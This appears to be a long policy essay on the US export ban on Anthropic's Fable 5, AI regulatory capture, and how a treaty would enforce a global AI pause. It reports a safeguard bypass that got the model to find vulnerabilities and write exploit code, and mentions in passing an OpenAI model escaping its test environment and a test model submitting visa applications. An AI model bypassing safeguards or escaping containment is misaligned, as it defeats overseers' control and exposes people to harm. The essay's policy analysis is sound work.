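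The government lifted the controls after Anthropic made several security promises, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

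None of the announced changes concerned nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. The government was probably worried about what the model would do for any user, and nationality mattered because export law applies only when a foreigner is involved.

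### Why did the government act?

The best-documented explanation for the order is a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Both sides agree that someone showed the government a way to bypass them, and Anthropic has confirmed that the method came from researchers at Amazon. The method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts from the administration's side and from Anthropic differ on how serious the bypass was and what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An unnamed official also told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's two posts do not mention such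 a request and describe the findings as minor. The company reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

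But the government could reasonably have worried about the next bypass. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the same abilities. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. An official who believed this might want the model off the market while the government repaired its own systems. The official who spoke to Axios, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, gave roughly that reason and thought the repairs might take a few weeks. By that reasoning, though, a better filter against one technique should not have been enough to lift the ban, so either the repairs went quickly or this was only part of the explanation.

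According to Just Security, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Anthropic's confirmation covers the researchers' report but not Jassy's conversation, which rests on the Journal's reporting.

Any commercial motive is conjecture. Amazon develops its own AI models, so it might gain if a competitor's best product became unavailable. But it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it loses money when Claude goes offline. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the evidence and joined it in drafting a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. An executive with an honest safety concern could have made the call to the White House and done this later work.

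Another possibility is that officials were punishing Anthropic again over its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If those models were as dangerous, leaving them unrestricted would look like selective enforcement.

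There is also a fair amount of evidence against this explanation. The complaint came from outside the government, and the department that acted on it was not the one Anthropic was fighting in court. The ban ended in less than three weeks, on terms Anthropic called constructive. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. Anthropic received an order instead, but if Sacks is right, it had already turned down a request.

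Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased with the decision, but not that he had any part in it. No private record has emerged like the Nixon tapes or the memo in which the Pentagon complained about Anthropic's behaviour in the press. Retaliation therefore remains conjecture, although the old quarrel may have made officials less patient with Anthropic than with another company.

The least supported explanation, also conjecture, is that the government objected to access Anthropic had given a South Korean company. This would fit an order about foreign nationals, but an objection to one customer would not explain a ban on every foreigner, or why the government accepted a new classifier as part of the solution. Neither Anthropic's timeline nor Sacks's account, as Rozenshtein relates it, mentions such an objection.

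### Is there now an unwritten licensing system?

*Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy, said the directive meant that developers now "need the government's permission to release a frontier AI model". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, developed the argument at length. On the right, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute blamed Anthropic for inviting controls but called the directive "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

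An unwritten licensing system exists only if an authority decides which models may launch, developers wait for its decision, those who don't wait face a penalty, and this happens regularly for comparable models. Published standards and a right of appeal would make the system fairer, but it can be a licensing system without them.

| What the system would need | Evidence that it exists | What is missing |
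|---|---|---|
| An authority that decides | Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" | One responsible office: the NSA sets the threshold for review, but Commerce imposed and lifted the ban |
| Developers who wait | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared a broad launch in July | A legal duty to wait; Anthropic launched Fable 5 despite the administration's reported attempt to stop it |
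| A penalty for not waiting | Anthropic lost both models for 18 days | A penalty designed for this purpose; export law covers only foreign access |
| Regular application | The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August | The text of the framework, and more cases than two companies in four weeks |

The evidence is strongest for a penalty. For 18 days, Anthropic formally needed an export licence before a foreigner could use either model. Wilfully breaking export rules can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

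OpenAI's case shows how such a penalty might influence companies that never receive an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. The company could legally have gone ahead, but on 26 June Anthropic's public model had been offline for two weeks, and nobody outside the government knew that the ban would end four days later. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so cooperation delayed OpenAI by about 12 days. The Center for American Progress calls Anthropic's treatment an implicit threat to every developer. OpenAI may equally have agreed because it shared the concern or wanted good relations with the government, and its public statement mentions only its "ongoing engagement" with officials.

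The case is weakest on whether the government applies these controls regularly. Two launches in one summer could be the start of a system or a hurried reaction to the first models that frightened the government. The administration did not publish the framework it reportedly completed in August, so outsiders can't check what developers are expected to do under it. A better test is whether a developer can launch a model above the NSA's threshold without the government's agreement and face no consequences, which would show that the system is voluntary, or whether every developer waits for private approval, as the critics' view implies. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that in June and July the government controlled the release of two companies' newest models much as a licensing authority would.

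The administration's answer has to be pieced together from its documents and its allies' statements. The order makes participation voluntary and states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Sacks described the export controls as a reluctant last resort against one company that would not fix a dangerous flaw. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the policy as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country ahead in AI.

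The order and the directive don't conflict legally, because the order's disclaimer covers only the review scheme and the directive used a separate power, though the Center for American Progress sees a "stark contradiction" between them. Lutnick's word "approve" may likewise refer only to lifting the export ban. But the disclaimer gives little protection to a developer deciding whether to launch a model, because officials can still use another law to stop the launch.

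The Center for American Progress also describes how a president could abuse the scheme. He might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or approve a model from a company his family had invested in while delaying a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, and the first would need a developer's help, because developers and officials choose the partners together. But a developer with a product awaiting clearance might agree to help, and the public might never find out. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

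### What has the government added since?

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can demand documents and testimony, but it needs a court to compel a company that refuses, and it normally has to hold a hearing before ordering a company to change its business practices. The Commerce Department took a model off the market by letter, which the FTC can't do.

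There is no public evidence that politics prompted this inquiry. Its breadth makes a vendetta less likely, although an agency can question a whole industry and then pursue one company. The FTC's recent record gives some reason for concern. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group that had criticised Elon Musk's social network X, because she found the demand was probably retaliatory.

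Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name follows a September order requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump did not specify any authority for it in his announcement, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies had signed with him on 29 September.

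The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force is expected to examine how companies report breaches and other incidents, and what the government can do about them under existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

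The task force's leaders have already warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". The task force has no known power to punish either, but some of its members have that power. One vice chair, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic, will build the system developers use to report their failures. Another leader is FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. A company that reports an incident may therefore be giving evidence to an official who can investigate it, or to one it is fighting in court.

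The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. It was reasonable to examine this incident, and nothing suggests that officials chose it for political reasons. To find out whether officials treat companies equally, someone outside the administration would need to compare the reports that lead to further action with those that are quietly closed.

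The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil AI cases, recommend priorities and be the main contact with Clayton's group, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Of the three bodies, it is the closest to serious penalties, because the department can prosecute. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle.

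The underlying memo does not appear to require the task force's approval. Notifying a central body has a legitimate purpose, since it stops two offices from unknowingly investigating the same company. But it also tells senior political appointees about a case while they can still influence it. Nixon could order his officials to drop the ITT appeal only because he knew about it. The National Law Review predicts that defence lawyers will use the task force as another place to plead their clients' case, which could favour companies with good connections in Washington. No evidence has emerged that anyone has used the task force to help or hurt a particular developer.

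On 3 December administration officials met the six companies that signed the accord, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and agreed dates for carrying it out. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord itself appears to have no legal force. But the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deceiving its customers, so a developer that misses these dates could give the agency grounds for a case.

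## How do established AI companies bend regulation in their favour?

The six companies that met administration officials on 3 December each have billions of dollars at stake in how the government treats AI. Hardly any of their customers have enough at stake to read the accord, let alone hire a lobbyist. George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that this kind of imbalance lets an industry get the rules it wants even when most voters would reject them.

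### Why a few companies can outdo the public

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated that American limits on oil imports cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices but were worth only $2.5 billion to the industry. Divided among roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to about $25 each. A day spent studying oil policy would have taken time worth about that much, and one letter to Congress would almost certainly have changed nothing. But if 250 companies had shared the $2.5 billion equally, each would have gained $10 million a year. Such a company could sensibly spend $1 million on lobbying if this raised its chance of keeping the limits by more than ten percentage points.

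Politicians face the same imbalance. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies but wins few votes, because the people this protects barely notice.

Stigler also explained why industries often ask for rules when they could ask for money. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who claim a share of it, whereas a rule that blocks newcomers lets existing firms keep the whole gain. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control who may enter it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

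Companies can also use rules to hold back a competing industry. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The truck does the same damage to the road in both cases, so road protection can't explain the difference. AI developers could end up in the truckers' position. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would face pressure from schools, healthcare providers, lawyers and media companies whose business AI threatens, as well as from the developers.

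Stigler's evidence was weaker than his claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He tested whether American states licensed occupations earlier where those occupations were larger and more concentrated in cities. Over half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". He also saw limits on what big companies could get. Under oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market.

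Later economists have moderated the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large companies. Drug rules require trials to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms that Congress passed in 2010 imposed high fixed costs, and many small banks left the market. Both sets of rules have a serious public purpose, so a rule that favours large companies is not proof that they obtained it.

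Several features of AI make capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast technical change, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few hands. It warns that lawmakers who act in haste will rely on the dominant companies for expertise. By Stigler's reasoning, a handful of companies can also organise a campaign more easily than thousands can, because each has less opportunity to let the others pay for it. But he also found that states were less likely to license occupations whose members worked mostly for businesses, because those businesses had reason to resist higher prices. Banks, manufacturers and software companies buy a lot of AI, and they could likewise resist a rule that left them with only two or three suppliers.

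### Weak rules and closed markets

An industry that captures its regulator may get rules too weak to constrain anyone, or strict rules that keep competitors out. Weak rules help every developer but leave the public at risk of accidents. Barriers to entry help incumbents, but they shut out start-ups and raise prices for customers. Companies that lobby together against a safety requirement may therefore disagree about whether developers should need a licence.

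Large companies can also ask the government to require what they already do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a former congressional staffer who described this strategy. Suppose an incumbent spends $10 million a year testing its models for dangerous abilities. If a new law requires the same tests, the incumbent pays nothing extra, while its competitors have to spend $10 million. The public may still gain, because more models get tested.

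Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. A bad rule that no company influenced doesn't qualify, and neither does a good rule that companies lobbied for. This definition is sensible but makes capture hard to prove, since people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

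### What do interviews and news reports show?

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider at all, came up in 15 interviews. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, or published their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for legislation. One interviewee said companies like to argue over technical details, where outsiders can rarely keep up.

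Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. In 2023, 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington represented industry. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which universities depend on companies for money or computing power and may choose their research accordingly. Nine covered information management, such as withholding details of how a company trained its model.

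Most interviewees who discussed the content of rules feared that industry influence would make the rules too weak or block them altogether. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought developers weren't yet commercially successful enough to be building barriers, but that reason no longer holds because the largest developers now earn billions of dollars a year. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good argument for the largest models.

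New companies also lobby for weak rules. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

The interviews show what well-placed outsiders believed at the time, but not how much any tactic changed a law. Wei and colleagues did not choose their 17 interviewees at random, so another group might have ranked the tactics differently. They also contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so no one from these companies could explain a meeting that looked suspicious from outside. Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

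In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that experts had gathered while discussing capture, and 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. The most common justification for companies' conduct was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

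The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Neither lobbying figure measures how common lobbying is, because experts who share articles about capture will naturally pick ones that contain it, and Reuters can't report a private meeting it never hears about.

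Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This removes simple mistakes, but another pair might have reached a different consensus.

Some of the categories also assume industry influence that a sceptic would want proved. For example, the coders often found "government adopting industry framing" in articles where someone argued for competitiveness. A minister who says that strict rules will drive companies abroad may be repeating a lobbyist's claim or may have reached the same view from the evidence, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a news article. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study is more useful as a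 catalogue of tactics to look for.

### How a fixed cost keeps competitors out

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run tests, hire auditors and file reports, at a cost of $10 million a year whatever the company's size. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, which could bankrupt it. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05%, a share 400 times smaller.

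An incumbent may therefore want a rule that costs it money. Suppose a law costs a company with $20 billion in sales $10 million, but keeps out a competitor that would have taken 1% of those sales, or $200 million. If the company makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of the sales it keeps, the law saves it $40 million. The company ends up $30 million ahead without bribing or misleading anyone.

Lawmakers can largely prevent this by exempting small companies. The table shows the effect of a threshold at $500 million in annual revenue.

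| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption lets the start-up enter the market, so the incumbent loses its $40 million gain but still pays the $10 million. A company that supported the law only to keep competitors out should now oppose it.

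The threshold could discourage growth. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would spend half of its extra revenue on compliance, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to an incumbent. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing in the duties. Compliance would also cost a company with $500 million in revenue 40 times as large a share of its revenue as it would cost one with $20 billion, and the smaller company may be the incumbent's most serious challenger. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these problems by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with over $5 billion in revenue, for which $10 million in compliance costs is at most 0.2% of revenue.

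But a small company can build a dangerous model, and a revenue threshold would exempt it. A threshold based on computing power comes closer to measuring the danger, though it also covers a start-up that has raised enough money to train one very large model. The $10 million may not matter much to that start-up, because if training costs $1 billion, compliance adds only 1%. This supports the interviewee who dismissed regulatory barriers. But for a company that adapts someone else's model for $2 million, the same compliance bill would be five times its development cost. Whether the law protects incumbents therefore depends a lot on whether it covers such companies.

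Companies can also lobby over the threshold at which rules apply. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Such lobbying can turn an exemption meant to protect start-ups into a way to weaken the rules for everyone.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) measurably helped large companies, at least for a while. It limits how companies process personal data, and authorities began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used during 2018 for services such as advertising, video and counting visitors.

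One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms. By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25.3% in the first week, was still 6.3% higher than before enforcement.

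In this case the websites' choices made the market more concentrated, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites might expect large suppliers to offer a better product or to comply more reliably. The same could happen in AI. A hospital that has to answer for the model it uses may choose the developer with the largest legal department, and exempting small developers from every duty would not prevent that.

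Johnson and colleagues could not observe prices, so they did not show that anyone paid more. Websites had been adding suppliers for years before the law, which makes the later recovery hard to interpret. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer. The study also gives no evidence that Google or Facebook sought the law, so it does not show capture.

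### Lobbying, campaign money and phone calls

AI companies' public positions have changed with the political climate. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the industry, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that 15 months later the company was lobbying against a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required safety documentation and review from the largest developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic at first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

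AI Now sees this as proof that the companies never meant what they said. That may be so, but a company can honestly support regulation in general and dislike a particular bill. OpenAI's opposition also doesn't refute the idea that incumbents want barriers to entry, because SB 1047 would have placed its burdens mainly on incumbents without protecting them from new competitors.

By the 2026 election campaign, AI companies and their investors were funding opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, has raised more than $125 million, according to cainhillier's newsletter post *Capitol Hill Climbing*. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic is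 a major donor to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Public First Action is a social welfare organisation, the kind of group whose applications for tax-exempt status the IRS once delayed.

This money can influence politicians who never receive any of it. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such money can deter legislators in the same way that officials can deter companies. A legislator who sees a rival receive $5 million may drop a bill before anyone spends money against her.

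The sums do not show which side is trying to serve the public interest. Leading the Future's donors would profit from weak rules, and Anthropic might profit from strict ones if it already does most of what they require. Both may believe what they argue. Because both sides have wealthy donors, whichever side loses can accuse the other of capture.

In the clearest reported case of direct access in 2026, Trump rejected the draft review order on 21 May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks phoned him to argue that its 90-day review window would slow American developers in their race with China. Buntz, who writes for the trade magazine R&D World, reported this in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (2026) but does not say how he learned of the calls. The June order cut the window to 30 days.

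If the report is right, the heads of xAI and Meta, which both build frontier models, helped cut the review period by two-thirds. That would satisfy the influence part of Wei and colleagues' definition. Whether the cut harmed the public is less clear. A tester with 90 days might find a dangerous flaw that a tester with 30 would miss, but a long delay could also keep a useful defensive tool from hospitals and power companies. Trump may also have had his own doubts about the draft.

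The shorter window helped every company with a model to release, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the calls look like an effort to weaken a rule for the whole industry. A few weeks later, Amazon reportedly complained about Anthropic, a competitor, and a restriction on Anthropic followed. Executives with access to the White House can evidently push for looser rules across the industry or for restrictions on a rival.

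### When companies complain of capture

Companies also try to defeat rules they dislike by claiming that regulators have been captured, a tactic some call reverse regulatory capture. An investor who would lose money under a safety law can say that the law is a plot by the biggest developers to crush start-ups. This sounds like a defence of competition and appeals to people who distrust large companies. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, including in evidence Andreessen Horowitz gave to a House of Lords committee in 2023. They also cite research on ride-hailing in Boston, where claims of capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

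People with a stake in a rule can still be right about it. If a law really would cost every start-up $10 million, that is true no matter who says it. Sceptics should therefore examine the rule as well as the motives of the people arguing about it, and scrutinise companies that support regulation as closely as those that oppose it.

Offering to exempt start-ups from a bill is one way to test why companies oppose or support it. A company that objects because the bill would crush small developers should drop that objection once they are exempt. If it then finds another reason to oppose the bill, it was probably worried about its own costs. An incumbent that supports the bill for safety should accept an exemption for companies whose models are too weak to cause serious harm, while one that wants protection from competitors will try to keep them covered.

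It also helps to compare the details of a rule with the danger it is supposed to prevent, as with the trucks in Texas and Louisiana. A requirement that developers stop thieves from copying their models addresses an obvious risk. A requirement that they employ at least 100 security staff would favour large companies, because a small developer might protect its model well with ten.

A company's support for a rule means more if the company would have to do something new to comply. If Anthropic or OpenAI backs a law that requires only the tests it already runs, it has to change little, and the law may burden its competitors. A company gives something up when it backs a law that would delay its own next model or open its records to inspectors. Lawmakers can check this by asking each company which of its current practices would have to change.

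Comparing a company's statements over time is useful too, especially if some date from before it had money at stake. A sudden reversal that matches a change in its interests is suspicious, though new evidence can also lead to an honest change of mind. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so speeches and press releases are only part of the record.

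Researchers can measure a rule's effects once it is in force. Stigler reported that the number of licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously. Mergers could explain some of that decline, but many people still wanted to enter the business, with new applicants filing more than 5,000 requests a year by the time he wrote. An AI regulator could publish similar figures on who applies, how long each applicant waits, and whom it refuses.

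Several of these tests depend on records, and private conversations often leave none. American law requires registered lobbyists to report the issues they work on, but an executive who phones the president now and then generally doesn't have to register. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

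## Would enforcing a worldwide halt on AI require dangerous powers?

A captured agency or a vindictive president can do only limited harm abroad. Some people who believe advanced AI could kill everyone want a worldwide halt, which somebody would have to enforce in every country. Critics think the enforcers could become as dangerous as the AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI in which everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. The participants roughly agreed that a successful pause would ban models trained with more computing power than some limit, such as GPT-4's, and either leave smaller models alone or have an agency vet them. They disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would make things better or worse.

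### The argument from enforcement to tyranny

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) considers a halt with no fixed end that delays the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Barnett was unsure about brief pauses, but thought one might turn into a long pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a plan to close every plant. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so a pause that lasts until someone does could go on for decades. Governments might also be afraid to end it, because developers could suddenly train much stronger models on the hardware that had accumulated during the pause.

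Any country would have a strong incentive to break a worldwide halt on AI. Barnett thought that a country building advanced AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of tax havens because of a similar incentive, since low taxes attract other countries' money. A lasting halt would therefore need very strong global coordination, probably a world government, and perhaps war against countries that refused to join.

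Enforcement also gets harder as training gets cheaper. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in seven to ten years, after about three and a half halvings. Algorithms may improve even faster. Barnett cites a very uncertain estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months.

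At first the enforcers could watch large data centres, but eventually they might have to watch anyone with a good computer. They would also have to police research papers, because small teams produce many of the new algorithms and publish them. Barnett quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of where this could lead, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch the feed whenever software detects something suspicious.

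Barnett expects that the distrust and corruption under such a regime could outlast the halt, much as East Germans still vote differently decades after communism ended. If the regime survived for centuries, people might come to see technological stagnation as normal. Other opponents of a pause count permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so they weigh it directly against the risk of extinction.

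The incentive to cheat and the falling cost of training are the best-supported parts of this argument. Barnett himself called the need for a police state uncertain and did not find the centuries of stagnation particularly plausible. One reader replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the halt rather than accept totalitarian rule. If that is right, the halt would probably fail before it produced a tyranny, and that failure would still be a serious problem for its supporters.

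Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. But he did not think anyone had shown that a catastrophe was imminent, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well. An OpenAI model has since broken out of its testing environment, so GPT-4's good behaviour is less reassuring than it was in 2023.

### What would a treaty control?

Researchers at MIRI, the institute that campaigns for a halt, have drafted a treaty that spells out how enforcement would work (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They want to stop everyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build such systems safely. They think this could take decades, and they admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign.

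The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using them but could train them further only by a limited amount. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission.

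Inspectors cannot check a computer they don't know about, so the draft also controls chips. It measures computing capacity in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s can perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so the two limits take

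10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster the treaty permits could secretly train a model that requires approval, but would need two years to train one that is banned outright.

| Measure | Effect on companies and governments | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | They declare every larger cluster within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days | Very few people own this many chips; those who do may have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely |
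| Monitoring of chip use | They accept inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, and switch chips off if nobody can verify what they are doing | People can still use existing models |
| Control of chip sales | They give 14 days' notice of each transfer and need approval; sales to countries outside the treaty are normally forbidden | Police may run sting operations against smugglers |
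| Research restrictions | They stop prohibited work on general-purpose training methods and better AI chips | Researchers can face penalties for doing, teaching or publishing such work |
| Checks on research | Selected high-risk organisations accept embedded auditors from the United States and China | Officials interview current and former AI researchers and track where they work |
| Challenge inspections | They open a suspected site within 24 hours | Officials may search people leaving the site |

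The chip rules would mostly affect companies and governments, but the research rules would reach individual scientists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, whom a government could realistically track. But millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and the penalties would have to be severe enough to deter them. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

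Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because, like Barnett, they worry that training will need less computing power. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was a year earlier. If that continued for four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², or nine days on 16 unmonitored chips. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including people's own. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring would be wrong and might not work, so they would suppress the research that makes it necessary.

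This answers Barnett only if the research ban holds. If new algorithms leak anyway, the enforcers will have to lower the chip limit, and Scher and colleagues already mention eight chips as a possibility. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but finding those below 100 could be quite difficult. Each cut would therefore require more intrusive searches of smaller organisations.

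### Who would control the enforcers?

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates monitoring. The council could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other countries that had joined.

The draft does include protections. It leaves research on specific uses such as medicine unrestricted, and inspectors may not take data away from a training site. A researcher's home government may observe interviews to prevent misconduct. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum if they needed it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could act alone to change the limits, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

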